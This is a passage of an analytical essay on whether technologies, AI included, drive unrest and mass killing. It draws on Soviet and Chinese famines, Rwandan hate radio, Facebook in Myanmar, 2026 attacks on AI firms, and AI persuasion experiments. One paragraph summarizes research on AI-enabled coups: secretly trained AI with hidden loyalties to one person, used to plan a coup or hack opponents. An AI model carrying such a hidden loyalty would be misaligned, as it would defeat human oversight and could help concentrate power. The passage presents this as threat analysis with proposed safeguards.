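Wooldridge draws the opposite lesson and expects rebellions on an unprecedented scale unless governments handle AI properly. His main precedents, the Luddites and the American populists of the late nineteenth century, show that machines and powerful companies can cause lasting anger. But neither movement came close to civil war, so they do not support such an extreme forecast. His better argument is that AI is spreading much faster than earlier technologies did.

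Caprettini and Voth suggest that the speed of automation helps explain whether it leads to unrest. More recent automation, such as the replacement of telephone operators, spread fairly gradually and affected a small part of the workforce. Threshing machines quickly removed the main winter work of a whole class of people and created no skilled jobs. If AI did the same to office workers, the Swing riots would be a better guide than the replacement of telephone operators.

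### Jobs, income and opinion in 2026

The evidence on jobs is mixed so far. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated in 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Wooldridge cites a World Economic Forum estimate that AI might displace 92 million jobs by 2030. The same report expected economic and technological changes to create 170 million jobs, for a net increase.

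Workers' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to the International Business Times, and 2026 may be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The share began falling long before modern AI, so AI cannot explain most of the decline. But a further fall could make relief harder to pay for, because governments raise much of their revenue by taxing wages. Ponticelli and Voth's results suggest that raising other taxes would cause less unrest than cutting benefits.

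Fear is growing faster than measured job losses. Wooldridge cites polls in which 66% of American voters fear AI and 40% of Americans fear losing their jobs to technology, up from 28% two years earlier. The Soufan Center (2025), a security research organization, warns that the perceived effect of AI on employment may matter more than its actual effect. Many of the Nazi party's new voters still had work, which gives this view some support.

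The United States has enough money and police to make a civil war over lost jobs unlikely, but its voters could still elect a government willing to use violence against people it blames for the job losses. Countries with weaker governments may be in more danger of civil war. The Philippines, for example, has well over a million jobs in call centres and similar services for foreign firms. If AI replaced those workers, much of the profit would go to companies abroad, and the Philippine government would have less revenue to help the people who lost their jobs.

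### Attacks on AI companies and data centres

Some people have already attacked AI companies, their staff and the infrastructure they use. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) describes an anarchist arson attack in November 2025 on the construction site of an AI data centre in Meudon, France. The attackers accused its owner of complicity in mass surveillance and in the war in Gaza. In January 2026 another anarchist network burned power cables in Berlin, cutting off 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses. It said it was opposing fossil fuels and the energy demands of AI data centres.

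On 6 April 2026, 13 bullets hit the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre. According to the Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge*, investigators reportedly found a note there that read "No Data Centers".

Four days later a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, starting a small fire on a gate. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, had travelled from Texas to kill Altman, and that he then tried to break into the company's headquarters carrying kerosene. It also alleges that he had a document that called for killing AI executives and investors. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that the document discussed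 "our impending extinction".

None of these attackers gave lost jobs as their motive. The closest case to an uprising over livelihoods happened in Nepal in 2025. The Soufan Center reports that demonstrators there burned a data centre, which disrupted internet access nationwide. They were protesting unemployment as well as corruption, but the data centre was not an AI facility.

Lubrano finds that most anti-technology attacks hit property and seldom cause casualties. How fast they are increasing is hard to measure because no complete database of them exists, and general terrorism databases often put them in broader categories such as "left-wing" or "anarchist". In *A Silent Escalation*, Lubrano (2026) nevertheless sees a gradual rise and warns that the attack on Altman's home could inspire imitators.

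Threats are more common than attacks and harder to interpret. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes threats against American officials and arrests at public meetings. In South Korea, police raided the home of a man who had told the chatbot Claude that he would blow up the headquarters of its developer, Anthropic, though he was apparently joking (Digital Journal, *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot*, 2026).

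Most opposition to AI is peaceful and often succeeds. Wooldridge counts 48 American data-centre projects, worth $156 billion, that local opponents blocked or delayed in 2025. People who can stop a project at a council meeting have less reason to use violence against it. The Soufan Center (2026) notes that many groups critical of AI publicly distanced themselves from the attack on Altman's home.

Some official responses could weaken that peaceful route. *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) reports that Philadelphia police scan social media for posts against AI data centres. The police have an obvious reason to look for threats, but Lubrano warns that treating lawful critics as a security problem can help extremists recruit. Tom's Hardware's *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects*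 reports that some councils have stopped taking public comment, but also that more than 500 towns have restricted data centres.

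## Mass death caused by governments pursuing rapid industrialization

The Luddites and the Swing rioters fought machines that employers had chosen to buy, and few people died. In the Soviet Union and China, governments themselves forced rapid industrialization, and even by the lowest estimates, more than 20 million people died in the resulting famines. Nearly all of these deaths were indirect and occurred in peacetime.

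The process began when rulers feared that their country was falling behind. The main way a poor farming country could pay for rapid industrialization was to take food and labour from the countryside. The food fed factory workers, and exporting some of it paid for machinery. Leaders set ambitious targets and punished officials who said a village could not meet them, so they were slow to learn of problems. When peasants hid grain or fled, leaders treated them as saboteurs.

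### Grain for machines in the Soviet Union

In *The Tasks of Business Executives*, Stalin (1931) told industrial managers that the Soviet Union was 50 to 100 years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up or "go under". He listed the foreign powers that had beaten Russia, from the Mongols to the Japanese, and blamed every defeat on its backwardness. Fear of decline, which can also lead a state into preventive war, led Stalin to extract more from his own population.

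About 80% of that population were peasants. From late 1929 the government forced them to give up their land and animals and join collective farms. Officials could search one collective granary much more easily than a hundred households, and could take everything above subsistence (Naumenko, *Stalin's Famine*). Peasants then had little reason to grow more. Many also slaughtered their animals rather than hand them over, which left fewer horses for ploughing.

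The Soviet state fed the cities with the grain and sold some of it abroad. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Soviet Grain Exports*, exports jumped in 1930, paid for industrial equipment, and continued during the famine.

Markevich, Naumenko and Qian (2024), in *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33*, reconstructed how much grain Ukraine grew and how much the state took. Officials had exaggerated the harvests in public, so the researchers worked back from secret records of the share collected:

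| Harvest | Grain grown in Ukraine (million tons) | Grain taken (million tons) | Share taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 23.2 | 7.7 | 33% |
| 1931 | 16.8 | 7.3 | 43% |
| 1932 | 9.1 | 4.2 | 46% |

The Soviet state took less grain in 1932 than the year before, but a larger share of a much smaller harvest. That left people in rural Ukraine with about 0.5 kilograms of grain a day each, when they needed nearly 0.8. If the state had taken nothing from them, they would have had about 1 kilogram. The other Soviet republics together grew enough to feed themselves without Ukrainian grain.

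News of starvation reached Moscow after the 1931 harvest, but the government did not lower its demands for grain. Hungry peasants ate their seed grain, which reduced the next harvest. In December 1932 the leadership accused Ukrainian nationalists of sabotaging grain collection and ordered local authorities to crush resistance. In January 1933 it closed the borders of Ukraine and the North Caucasus to peasants trying to leave. The Dmitriev Affair's *Famine, 1931-1933* reports that police stopped 220,000 fleeing peasants in February alone and sent 190,000 of them home.

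Estimates of deaths across the Soviet Union range from 5 million to 10.8 million, and the most cited figure is 7 million. Ukraine lost between 2.6 and 3.9 million people. Another 1 to 1.5 million died in Kazakhstan, where officials had seized the herds that most Kazakhs lived on.

Weather alone cannot explain so many deaths. Naumenko points out that the 1932 harvest was almost twice as large as the 1921 harvest, which also preceded a famine, and about the same size as the 1936 harvest, which did not. The government had also banned trade in food, so villages with spare grain could not sell it to villages that lacked it. They also had reason to hide any surplus, because revealing it would have brought the grain collectors back.

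### The dispute over intent in Ukraine

Historians such as Robert Conquest and Anne Applebaum argue that Stalin used the famine as a weapon against Ukraine. Davies and Wheatcroft, in *Stalin and the Soviet famine of 1932-33*, reject the idea of a deliberate starvation policy. They argue that the deaths were an unintended result of the leadership's attempt to industrialize far too fast and the two bad harvests that followed.

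In *Stalin and the Soviet Famine of 1932–33 Revisited*, Ellman (2007) takes a position between these. He agrees that Stalin did not plan a famine when collectivization began. But by early 1933 Stalin was publicly describing many peasants as class enemies or idlers, and in February, while people were starving, he quoted the line that those who do not work shall not eat. That winter the government planned to deport two million people. The secret police estimated the cost at 1.4 billion roubles, and by July the government had cut the target to 550,000. Ellman suggests that starvation served as a cheap substitute for deportation. The timing is consistent with this, but no known document shows that anyone made that calculation.

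The Holodomor Museum's *Export of grain* treats the continued grain exports as proof that the famine was intentional, because timber and oil earned the state more than grain did. Exports during the famine totalled about 1.8 million tons, enough to feed roughly six million people for a year. This was well below the approximately five million tons exported in 1931, so the government had partly responded to the shortage. Western observers suspected that it was also stockpiling grain in case of war with Japan, which had invaded Manchuria in 1931 (*Stalin, Grain Stocks and the Famine of 1932-1933*). All this shows that the leaders put machinery and defence ahead of peasants' lives, but not that they wanted the peasants dead.

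Markevich and colleagues approached the dispute statistically. Nobody recorded famine deaths by ethnic group, so they compared places with different shares of ethnic Ukrainians. Among provinces with similar harvests, those with a larger Ukrainian share had more deaths, and the state took more grain from them. This would not be expected if Ukrainians died only because they lived in grain regions with bad harvests. By Naumenko's account, an entirely Ukrainian province would have had 50 more deaths per 1,000 people than a province with no Ukrainians, when the normal death rate was about 20 per 1,000.

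The same pattern appeared among districts within the same province, and among Ukrainians living in Russia and Belarus. Markevich and colleagues calculate that if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as everyone else, famine deaths would have been 92% lower in Ukraine and 77% lower across the three republics. A cruder comparison gives a similar result. Between normal years and 1933, the death rate rose by about 42 per 1,000 in Ukraine and by about 8 per 1,000 in Russia and Belarus. If Ukraine's rate had risen only as much as theirs, its famine deaths would have been about 80% lower.

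This is strong evidence that Soviet policy was harsher on Ukrainians, but it does not show who was responsible. Naumenko writes that the bias could have come from Stalin, local officials or both, and that no document shows Stalin ordering it. The finding also means that industrialization explains less of the death toll. The drive for grain put all peasants at risk, but most of the deaths in Ukraine seem to have depended on how the government treated Ukrainian peasants in particular.

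### The Great Leap Forward

Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958, hoping to overtake British industry within fifteen years. In *Great Leap into Famine*, Ó Gráda (2011) stresses how poor China was at the time, with income per person about 4% to 6% of the American level. With incomes that low, even a modest planning mistake could cause deaths.

The government merged farms into huge communes and sent millions of peasants to build dams or make steel in small furnaces, often while crops went unharvested. It banned private stores of grain, fed people in communal kitchens and stopped them from moving elsewhere. This made the state the only source of food for most of the population.

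Local officials had good reason to exaggerate their harvests. In 1957 the Communist Party had punished more than half a million people as "rightists", and reporting a modest harvest could look like disloyalty. In one year, according to the reference publisher EBSCO, the government announced 375 million tons of grain when farmers had grown about 200 million. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the Leap at a party meeting. Mao dismissed him and began a new campaign against critics, just before the worst year of the famine.

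The disaster might have happened even without inflated reports. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) found that after the state took its share in 1959, the countryside still had an average of about 2,300 calories per person per day, more than the roughly 1,900 needed for heavy work. Yet millions starved, so the food must have been distributed very unevenly. Death rates were also higher in regions that normally grew more food per person, which was not true in other years.

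Meng and colleagues explain this by the way the government set quotas. It fixed them in advance from past output, took a larger share from productive regions, and could not adjust quickly when a harvest failed. Suppose two districts have equal populations and each needs 85 tons of grain to survive. Planners expect 200 tons from the fertile district and 120 from the poor one, and want to leave each with 110. They set quotas of 90 and 10 tons. Both harvests then come in 15% low, about the national fall per person in 1959:

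| | Fertile district | Poor district |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 200 | 120 |
| Quota | 90 | 10 |
| Actual harvest | 170 | 102 |
| Left after the quota | 80 | 92 |

The fertile district starves even though it grew far more and the two districts together still have enough food. If officials had taken the planned share of the actual harvest instead of a fixed amount, each district would have kept about 94 tons.

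Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism accounts for 32% to 43% of the deaths. They also cite research attributing about 16% to provincial leaders' political zeal. But Ó Gráda found that the famine was worst in China's poorest regions and where harvests fell most. The two results are hard to reconcile fully, but Ó Gráda relied on official harvest figures, while Meng and colleagues estimated harvests from weather, soil and other data that officials had less reason to falsify.

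China also exported grain in exchange for industrial equipment, as the Soviet Union had, but exports were only about 2% of production in the late 1950s. The government did not respond systematically to the famine until the summer of 1960. The famine ended in 1961, when the government sent large amounts of grain back to the countryside and began importing more grain than it exported.

### How many died in China

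Estimates of the death toll from China's Great Leap Forward famine range from 16.5 million to 45 million. Most demographers put it between 18 million and 32.5 million, according to Ó Gráda. The historian Frank Dikötter gives the highest figure. In a review of *Tombstone* for the London Review of Books, the political scientist James C. Scott calls that figure 10 million above most experts' estimates but "not preposterous".

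Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about how many people would have died anyway. Dikötter assumes a normal death rate of 10 per 1,000 a year, which Ó Gráda considers implausibly low for a country where the rate had been about 25 a decade earlier. China had about 650 million people, so assuming a rate of 15 instead of 10 would lower a three-year estimate of excess deaths by nearly 10 million.

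Some of the dead died from direct violence. ChinaFile's *Who Killed More* describes officials beating to death people suspected of hoarding grain or trying to escape to the cities. Dikötter estimates at least 2.5 million such killings, a number Ó Gráda regards as a weakly supported guess.

Intent is less disputed in China's famine than in Ukraine's. Ó Gráda argues that Mao and other leaders grasped the scale of the disaster late, and blames "reckless miscalculation and culpable ignorance" rather than a decision to starve people. Mao was reportedly shaken by reports from Henan province in October 1960, and his deputy Liu Shaoqi turned against the Leap after visiting his home village. But Mao had helped create this ignorance by punishing Peng.

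### Industrializing without famine

Rapid catch-up industrialization does not by itself cause mass famine. Japan after 1868, and South Korea and Taiwan from the 1950s and 1960s, industrialized fast without mass famine at home, even though all three took resources from farmers to do it.

Japan's new government raised most of its early revenue from a land tax, set in 1873 at 3% of the land's value. Peasants rioted, and in 1877 the government cut the rate to 2.5%. Taiwan's government controlled the supply of fertilizer and exchanged it for rice on terms that favoured the state. South Korea used American food aid to help keep grain prices low for city workers. In each case farmers mostly worked their own or rented land and kept what was left after taxes and forced sales, so they could store food or sell it.

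These states still committed a great deal of violence. Japan put down a samurai rebellion in 1877 in which well over 10,000 people died, fought wars with China and Russia, and by its own count killed more than 17,000 Korean resistance fighters between 1907 and 1911. Its rice requisitions in occupied Vietnam contributed to a famine in 1945 that killed perhaps a million people. Taiwan's government killed an estimated 18,000 to 28,000 people after an uprising in 1947, and South Korean forces killed tens of thousands of suspected leftists between 1948 and 1950. The worst killing in Taiwan and South Korea came before rapid growth and arose from the struggle over communism, so industrialization did not cause it.

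South Korea and Taiwan were dictatorships, so dictatorship alone does not explain the famines either. Stalin and Mao differed because they controlled nearly all the food and no one could make them stop. South Korea and Taiwan depended on American money and protection, and Japan's government made concessions to angry taxpayers.

Later events in the Soviet Union and China support the same conclusion. After the famines, both governments let peasants keep private plots and made smaller or more predictable demands for grain. Both countries continued to industrialize without another famine on that scale. India, which was also very poor, began building heavy industry under five-year plans in the 1950s and avoided such a famine too. The economist Amartya Sen credits its elections and free press, although he and Jean Drèze also calculated that India's death rate in ordinary years, which was higher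 than China's, caused as many extra deaths about every eight years as China's famine had.

The comparison rests on only a few cases, and the two worst are not independent, because China copied collective farming from the Soviet Union. Still, unchecked power explains the difference in deaths between these countries much better than the technology they were trying to acquire, which mainly gave their governments a reason to hurry.

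### Rulers who need fewer people

Governments are unlikely to starve their farmers to pay for data centres, because AI developers need chips, electricity and capital, and farming is a small part of the economy in both the United States and China. AI seems more likely to affect the risk of mass death by changing the constraints on rulers.

Even Stalin depended on officials who could fail to carry out his orders in full. In July 1932 he proposed making execution the usual penalty for stealing collective property. Courts and police passed more than 200,000 sentences under the resulting decree in 1932–33, but only about 11,000 were death sentences, and they did not carry out all of those. Ellman attributes this to officials who found the decree barbaric and impractical. Their leniency spared some peasants from execution but saved few from hunger, because the state still easily found people to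 search villages for grain.

Rulers also needed workers. Soviet and Chinese planners meant to leave peasants enough food to keep them productive, and China's leaders sent labourers back to the fields when farming collapsed. Markevich and colleagues found signs that Soviet planners sent extra tractors after the famine to make up for lost labour. Farm output recovered much sooner than the population did. If AI and robots could do almost all work, a ruler would lose little economically by letting people die.

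In Project Syndicate, the historian Harold James makes a related argument about soldiers. The mass armies that followed the French Revolution made politics more democratic, and governments extended the vote after both world wars partly to reward people for their sacrifices. James expects power to move away from the people again as machines take over the fighting. But Stalin and Hitler also raised mass armies, and they gave their soldiers no real say in politics. Still, leaders who depend on soldiers give them a chance to refuse. In August 1991, hardliners trying to seize power in Moscow failed partly because elite troops would not storm the parliament building.

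*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how that chance could disappear. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems built to obey one person. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a system to serve them, and it might stay loyal to them after an army adopted it. A small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a coup, develop weapons or hack an opponent's systems. Davidson and colleagues propose designing AI to refuse to help with coups, checking it for hidden loyalties and giving several institutions access to the best systems.

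They examine how a group might seize power, not what it would do afterwards, and many coups kill few people. They are relevant to mass death because a group that succeeded could face as little resistance as Stalin did. For now, the group would still need many people, because AI is far better at analysing documents and planning operations than robots are at guarding borders or searching houses.

A dispute in the United States has already raised the question of who can make a military AI refuse. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) says that American defence and intelligence agencies use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, extensively. But Anthropic wanted to rule out its use in autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans, and it rejected the Pentagon's final offer in February 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO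 a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*). The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld the designation in September, and according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

A company that can refuse a government's demands may restrain it, much as reluctant officials once did. But the same control over a model would let the company's leaders build in the hidden loyalties that Davidson and colleagues fear. A government can also pressure or replace one company more easily than thousands of officers.

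### Whether better information would prevent famine

AI could also make errors like those of 1958 less likely. Governments can already estimate harvests from satellite images without relying on local officials' reports, and AI could, within days, compare those images with data on weather, prices and deaths. In the example of the two districts, a government that knew the real harvests could have lowered the fertile district's quota in time. If Meng and colleagues are right, more flexible quotas might have prevented roughly a third or more of China's famine deaths, or at least five million on the lowest estimate of the toll.

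That benefit depends on leaders who want the truth and act on it. Peng warned Mao in 1959 and lost his post. An AI system trained to please a ruler might be no more likely to report the truth than a frightened county official. Any system would be useless if people could safely enter only good news.

Stalin's government knew that people were starving and responded by closing the borders. More accurate information might have made the famine worse in Ukraine, where some families survived on grain that collectors had failed to find.

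## New media and the mobilization of violence

Stalin and Mao needed obedient officials to take food from the countryside, but some mass killings also require tens of thousands of ordinary people to take part. Organizers can use a new medium to persuade people that violence is right or necessary, to tell them that others will act too and that nobody will punish them, and to coordinate attacks by spreading names, places and times.

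The second effect is coordination, which can occur without anyone changing their mind about the victims. Suppose 100 men in a village would each join an attack only if they expected at least 30 others to come. If each man privately receives a message urging violence, all of them may stay at home because nobody knows what the rest will do. A radio broadcast that everyone knows the others have heard could bring out all 100, because each man could then expect enough others to come.

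### Printing and the wars of religion

Johannes Gutenberg invented Europe's first movable-type printing press in Mainz, Germany, around 1450. By 1500, 60 of Europe's 100 largest cities had a press, and books had become about 85% cheaper. Martin Luther began his public dispute with the Catholic Church in 1517, and over the next three years his 30 publications sold more than 300,000 copies.

*Printing and Protestants* (Rubin, 2012) tested whether presses helped Luther's movement succeed. Cities with presses were often larger and more literate, so they might have become Protestant anyway. Rubin therefore estimated the effect of the press using each city's distance from Mainz, from which printing had spread. By this method, having a press by 1500 made a city 52 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1530, and 29 points more likely by 1600. The published version (Rubin, 2014) also puts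 the effect in 1600 at 29 points or more.

This method works only if distance from Mainz affected religion solely through printing. Protestant ideas also travelled with preachers and merchants, who would have reached nearby German cities first, so the estimate may be too high. Pettegree and Hall, in *Reformation and the Book*, question whether the German experience applies to other countries. Even in Germany, most people did not read Luther themselves. A small number of literate priests and scholars read the new works and preached their ideas to everyone else.

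The most direct link between printing and mass death is the German Peasants' War of 1524–26. Printers produced about 25,000 copies of the rebels' main list of demands within roughly two months, and as many as 100,000 people died, mostly peasants killed by the princes' armies. Luther himself opposed the revolt.

The worst killing came more than a century after Gutenberg's invention. The French Wars of Religion, which began in 1562, killed perhaps 2 to 4 million people. The Thirty Years' War began in 1618, nearly 170 years after the invention, and killed about 4.5 to 8 million. Hunger and disease caused most of the deaths in both conflicts.

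This long delay makes printing a poor explanation for when these wars broke out. Germany was mostly at peace for sixty years after a religious settlement in 1555, even though printing kept spreading. The French wars began after a king's sudden death left the throne to his young sons, and rival noble families fought for control. In the Thirty Years' War, Catholic France fought alongside Protestant Sweden against the Catholic Habsburgs, which suggests that power mattered at least as much as faith.

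Religious dissent could also lead to war without printing. The followers of the Czech reformer Jan Hus fought Catholic armies from 1419 to 1434, before Gutenberg built his press. Printing probably helped religious division spread across much more of Europe than Hus's movement had, but rulers and their rivalries determined when it turned into mass killing.

### Hate radio in Rwanda

In Rwanda, the medium and the killing were much closer in time. Between April and July 1994, extremists from the Hutu majority led the killing of at least 500,000 people, mostly from the Tutsi minority. Presenters on Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a station close to the extremists, called Tutsi cockroaches and urged listeners to exterminate them. They made clear that the new government would not punish killers. In and around the capital, Kigali, they also read out the names and locations of people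 to attack.

RTLM's founders probably put its transmitters where they expected a receptive audience, so comparing areas with and without a signal could be misleading. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, therefore used differences in reception caused by Rwanda's hills, which can block the signal to one village but not to its neighbour. He calculated how much of each of 1,065 villages had reception, then compared villages in the same local area, adjusting for altitude and distance from the transmitter. He measured participation by the number of people local courts later prosecuted for violence during the genocide.

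A village with full RTLM reception had 62% to 69% more participants in the violence than one with none. Reception of the state station, Radio Rwanda, had no clear effect. Radio Rwanda's broadcasts were less extreme, so the difference suggests that RTLM's content mattered.

RTLM also affected places without reception. Militia violence was higher in villages whose neighbours within 10 kilometres had reception. Interviews with killers suggest that local leaders and young militia members heard the broadcasts and then recruited people from nearby villages. As in the Reformation, the new medium seems to have influenced many people through a few who passed its message on in person.

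Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 participants, or 9.9% of the total, to RTLM. The share was 29% for militia violence and 6.5% for violence by other civilians. If deaths rose in proportion to participation, the station caused about 50,000 deaths. The true number could be higher, because militias and other armed groups probably did most of the killing.

Militia violence rose sharply only where most of a village could hear RTLM, as we would expect if people were more willing to act when they knew others had heard the same call. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2012), an earlier version of the study, includes a model in which media increase violence partly by making it easier to coordinate. But the estimates are too imprecise to separate this effect from persuasion.

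### How much the radio mattered

Straus argues in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* that radio had only a marginal effect on the Rwandan genocide. He surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators and found that most had joined after being recruited face to face, usually by an official or a group of violent men. When asked whether radio had led them to take part, 85% said no, and nobody named it as their main reason. The most violent known broadcasts also date mainly from mid-May onwards, when most of the victims were already dead.

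The argument from timing relies on few recordings. Richards, Baele and Coan (2019), in *Studying "Radio Machete"*, criticize Straus for analysing only 34 translated transcripts and not adequately justifying their selection. Only four of these came from the first month, when most of the killing took place. Perpetrators may also have preferred to say that the authorities made them kill.

Straus and Yanagizawa-Drott disagree less than they seem to. In Straus's survey, 15% of perpetrators said that radio had led them to take part, which is not far from Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate of a tenth. In a later chapter, *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), Straus stood by his main conclusion but accepted that RTLM had set off certain attacks. He attributes the genocide to a civil war, a state that could mobilize people in every village, and a long history of dividing them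 by ethnicity. An estimate of RTLM's average effect does not contradict that explanation, because the broadcasts may have worked only under those conditions.

In *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, Danning (2018) questions whether reception at home shows who listened. People took radios to work on the hillsides, gathered at neighbours' houses, and repeated what they had heard. One militia member listened on the roof of his shop and then came down to tell others. Danning also tested how often Yanagizawa-Drott's model correctly predicted which of two villages had more participants in the genocide. It was right 64.4% of the time with RTLM reception included and 64.5% without it.

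This is a good reason to distrust the precision of the estimate, but weaker evidence that the station had no effect. In the median village, only a tenth of the area had a signal, so even a real effect would do little to improve predictions for most villages. Random errors in measuring who listened would normally make the estimated effect too small. Danning suspects that the errors were not entirely random, because the terrain that affected reception may also have affected where people chose to live.

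Danning also cites the sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm, who found no significant link between RTLM coverage and killing when comparing communes, which each contained many villages. But the hills are useful mainly for comparing villages within a commune, and averaging over whole communes discards that comparison. An effect of roughly a tenth is plausible, though it could easily be half or twice that.

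The UN commander in Rwanda, Roméo Dallaire, asked foreign governments to jam the radio station RTLM. American officials estimated that jamming would cost about $4 million and decided against it. Opponents also cited concerns about free speech and Rwanda's sovereignty. Jamming would have had to begin almost immediately to save many lives, because most of the killing happened in April.

### German radio before and after Hitler took power

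Radio can also weaken an extremist movement, depending on who controls it. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), Maja Adena and colleagues compared places with better and worse radio reception. Between 1929 and 1932, the government used radio for news that supported it, and the Nazi vote grew more slowly where more people could listen. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and quickly gained control of broadcasting. By the election on 5 March, radio was winning votes for the Nazis. Economic hardship also helped the Nazis.

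Once the Nazis were in power, radio propaganda increased denunciations of Jews and antisemitic letters to a Nazi newspaper in places with a long history of antisemitism, but reduced them where antisemitism had historically been low. These results suggest that propaganda strengthens existing hatred more easily than it creates it, but they do not show how many deaths radio caused.

Broadcasts can provoke people they were not meant for. Danning cites a 2014 study by Stefano DellaVigna and colleagues, which found that Croatian villages with better reception of Serbian radio gave more support to extreme Croatian nationalists. But access to radio does not seem to make countries more violent in general. A 2015 study of Africa by T. Camber Warren linked higher radio ownership to less collective violence.

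### Phones and Facebook

Mobile phones make it easier both to organize attacks and to report them. Several studies of Africa have found more collective violence in areas with phone coverage. In Iraq, however, Jacob Shapiro and Nils Weidmann found fewer insurgent attacks after coverage expanded, perhaps because residents could safely inform on insurgents.

Social media let people persuade the public as well as communicate privately. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), the economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied more than 3,000 attacks on refugees in Germany from 2015 to early 2017. In weeks with more posts about refugees on the Facebook page of the far-right party Alternative for Germany, attacks rose more in towns where more people used Facebook. This link largely disappeared during major internet and Facebook outages.

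The outages are good evidence that Facebook contributed, since anti-refugee feeling would not disappear during an outage. The measure of Facebook use is rougher, because Müller and Schwarz based it partly on the number of local people active on Nutella's German Facebook page. Most of the attacks damaged property or injured people, and few were fatal, so the study provides little evidence about mass killing.

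Myanmar is the case where social media is most closely linked to mass killing. After foreign phone companies entered the country in 2014, the price of a SIM card fell from more than $100 to about $1.50, and many new users went online almost entirely through Facebook. In July 2014, a false rape accusation against Muslims spread on Facebook and led to riots in Mandalay in which two people died. Military personnel also ran Facebook pages disguised as celebrity fan sites and used them to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority.

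In August 2017, after attacks by Rohingya militants, Myanmar's army began burning Rohingya villages and killing their inhabitants. More than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh, and UN investigators considered 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate. The investigators concluded in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hate. Facebook acknowledged that it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence.

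Nobody has made an estimate for Myanmar like the one for Rwanda. Soldiers acting under orders did most of the killing, and they did not need Facebook to coordinate. Facebook may have had a larger effect on civilians, by making the public less likely to object and some local people more willing to help. The army had also persecuted the Rohingya for decades, and it drove about 200,000 of them into Bangladesh in 1978, before social media existed.

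### How persuasive AI is

Printers and broadcasters sent the same message to everyone, but AI can hold a different conversation with each person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how well AI does this compared with people. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics:

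| Persuader | Average change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

Speed seems to explain most of the AI systems' advantage. They wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while elite debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants also largely could not tell which claims were false, so a propagandist would gain little by being accurate.

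Among participants who answered again 5 to 10 months later, the change AI had produced had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

These conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the participants had agreed to take part. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, stress that people must receive a message before they can accept it. A chatbot has no effect on people who never discuss politics with it.

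Warnings can also weaken AI persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 people in total, in which a short general warning about AI persuasion gave some protection. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them and showing them its instructions made it less persuasive on all 60 policy issues tested. A simpler label had little effect. But a government or militia spreading propaganda would be unlikely to provide such a warning.

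### From opinion to violence

None of these experiments measured violence, and it would be unethical to run one that tried to cause it. Joining an attack can mean injury, prison or killing a neighbour, whereas agreeing more with a policy has no such consequences. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour were unrelated, and in which conversations full of information were less effective at producing political action.

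They also found that AI can persuade people to give away small amounts of money. Participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while professional canvassers raised it by less than 7. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. A short-lived effect could be enough for an organizer who needs people to act the same day, but a small donation is very weak evidence of whether someone would take part in violence.

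AI could partly replace the recruiters who went from house to house in Rwanda, because it can talk to thousands of people at once and answer each one's doubts. But some of those recruiters arrived in armed groups, and Hutu who refused to take part had reason to fear for their lives. A chatbot cannot physically attack people who refuse, and a private conversation with one does not show users that their neighbours will join in, although AI could create that impression by running large numbers of fake accounts.

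AI seems most dangerous where a government or militia already wants to kill and has armed followers. It could help that group write propaganda in every local language, find targets and keep thousands of recruits informed. Without such organizers, AI might still persuade a few isolated people to attack, which is mainly a terrorism risk.

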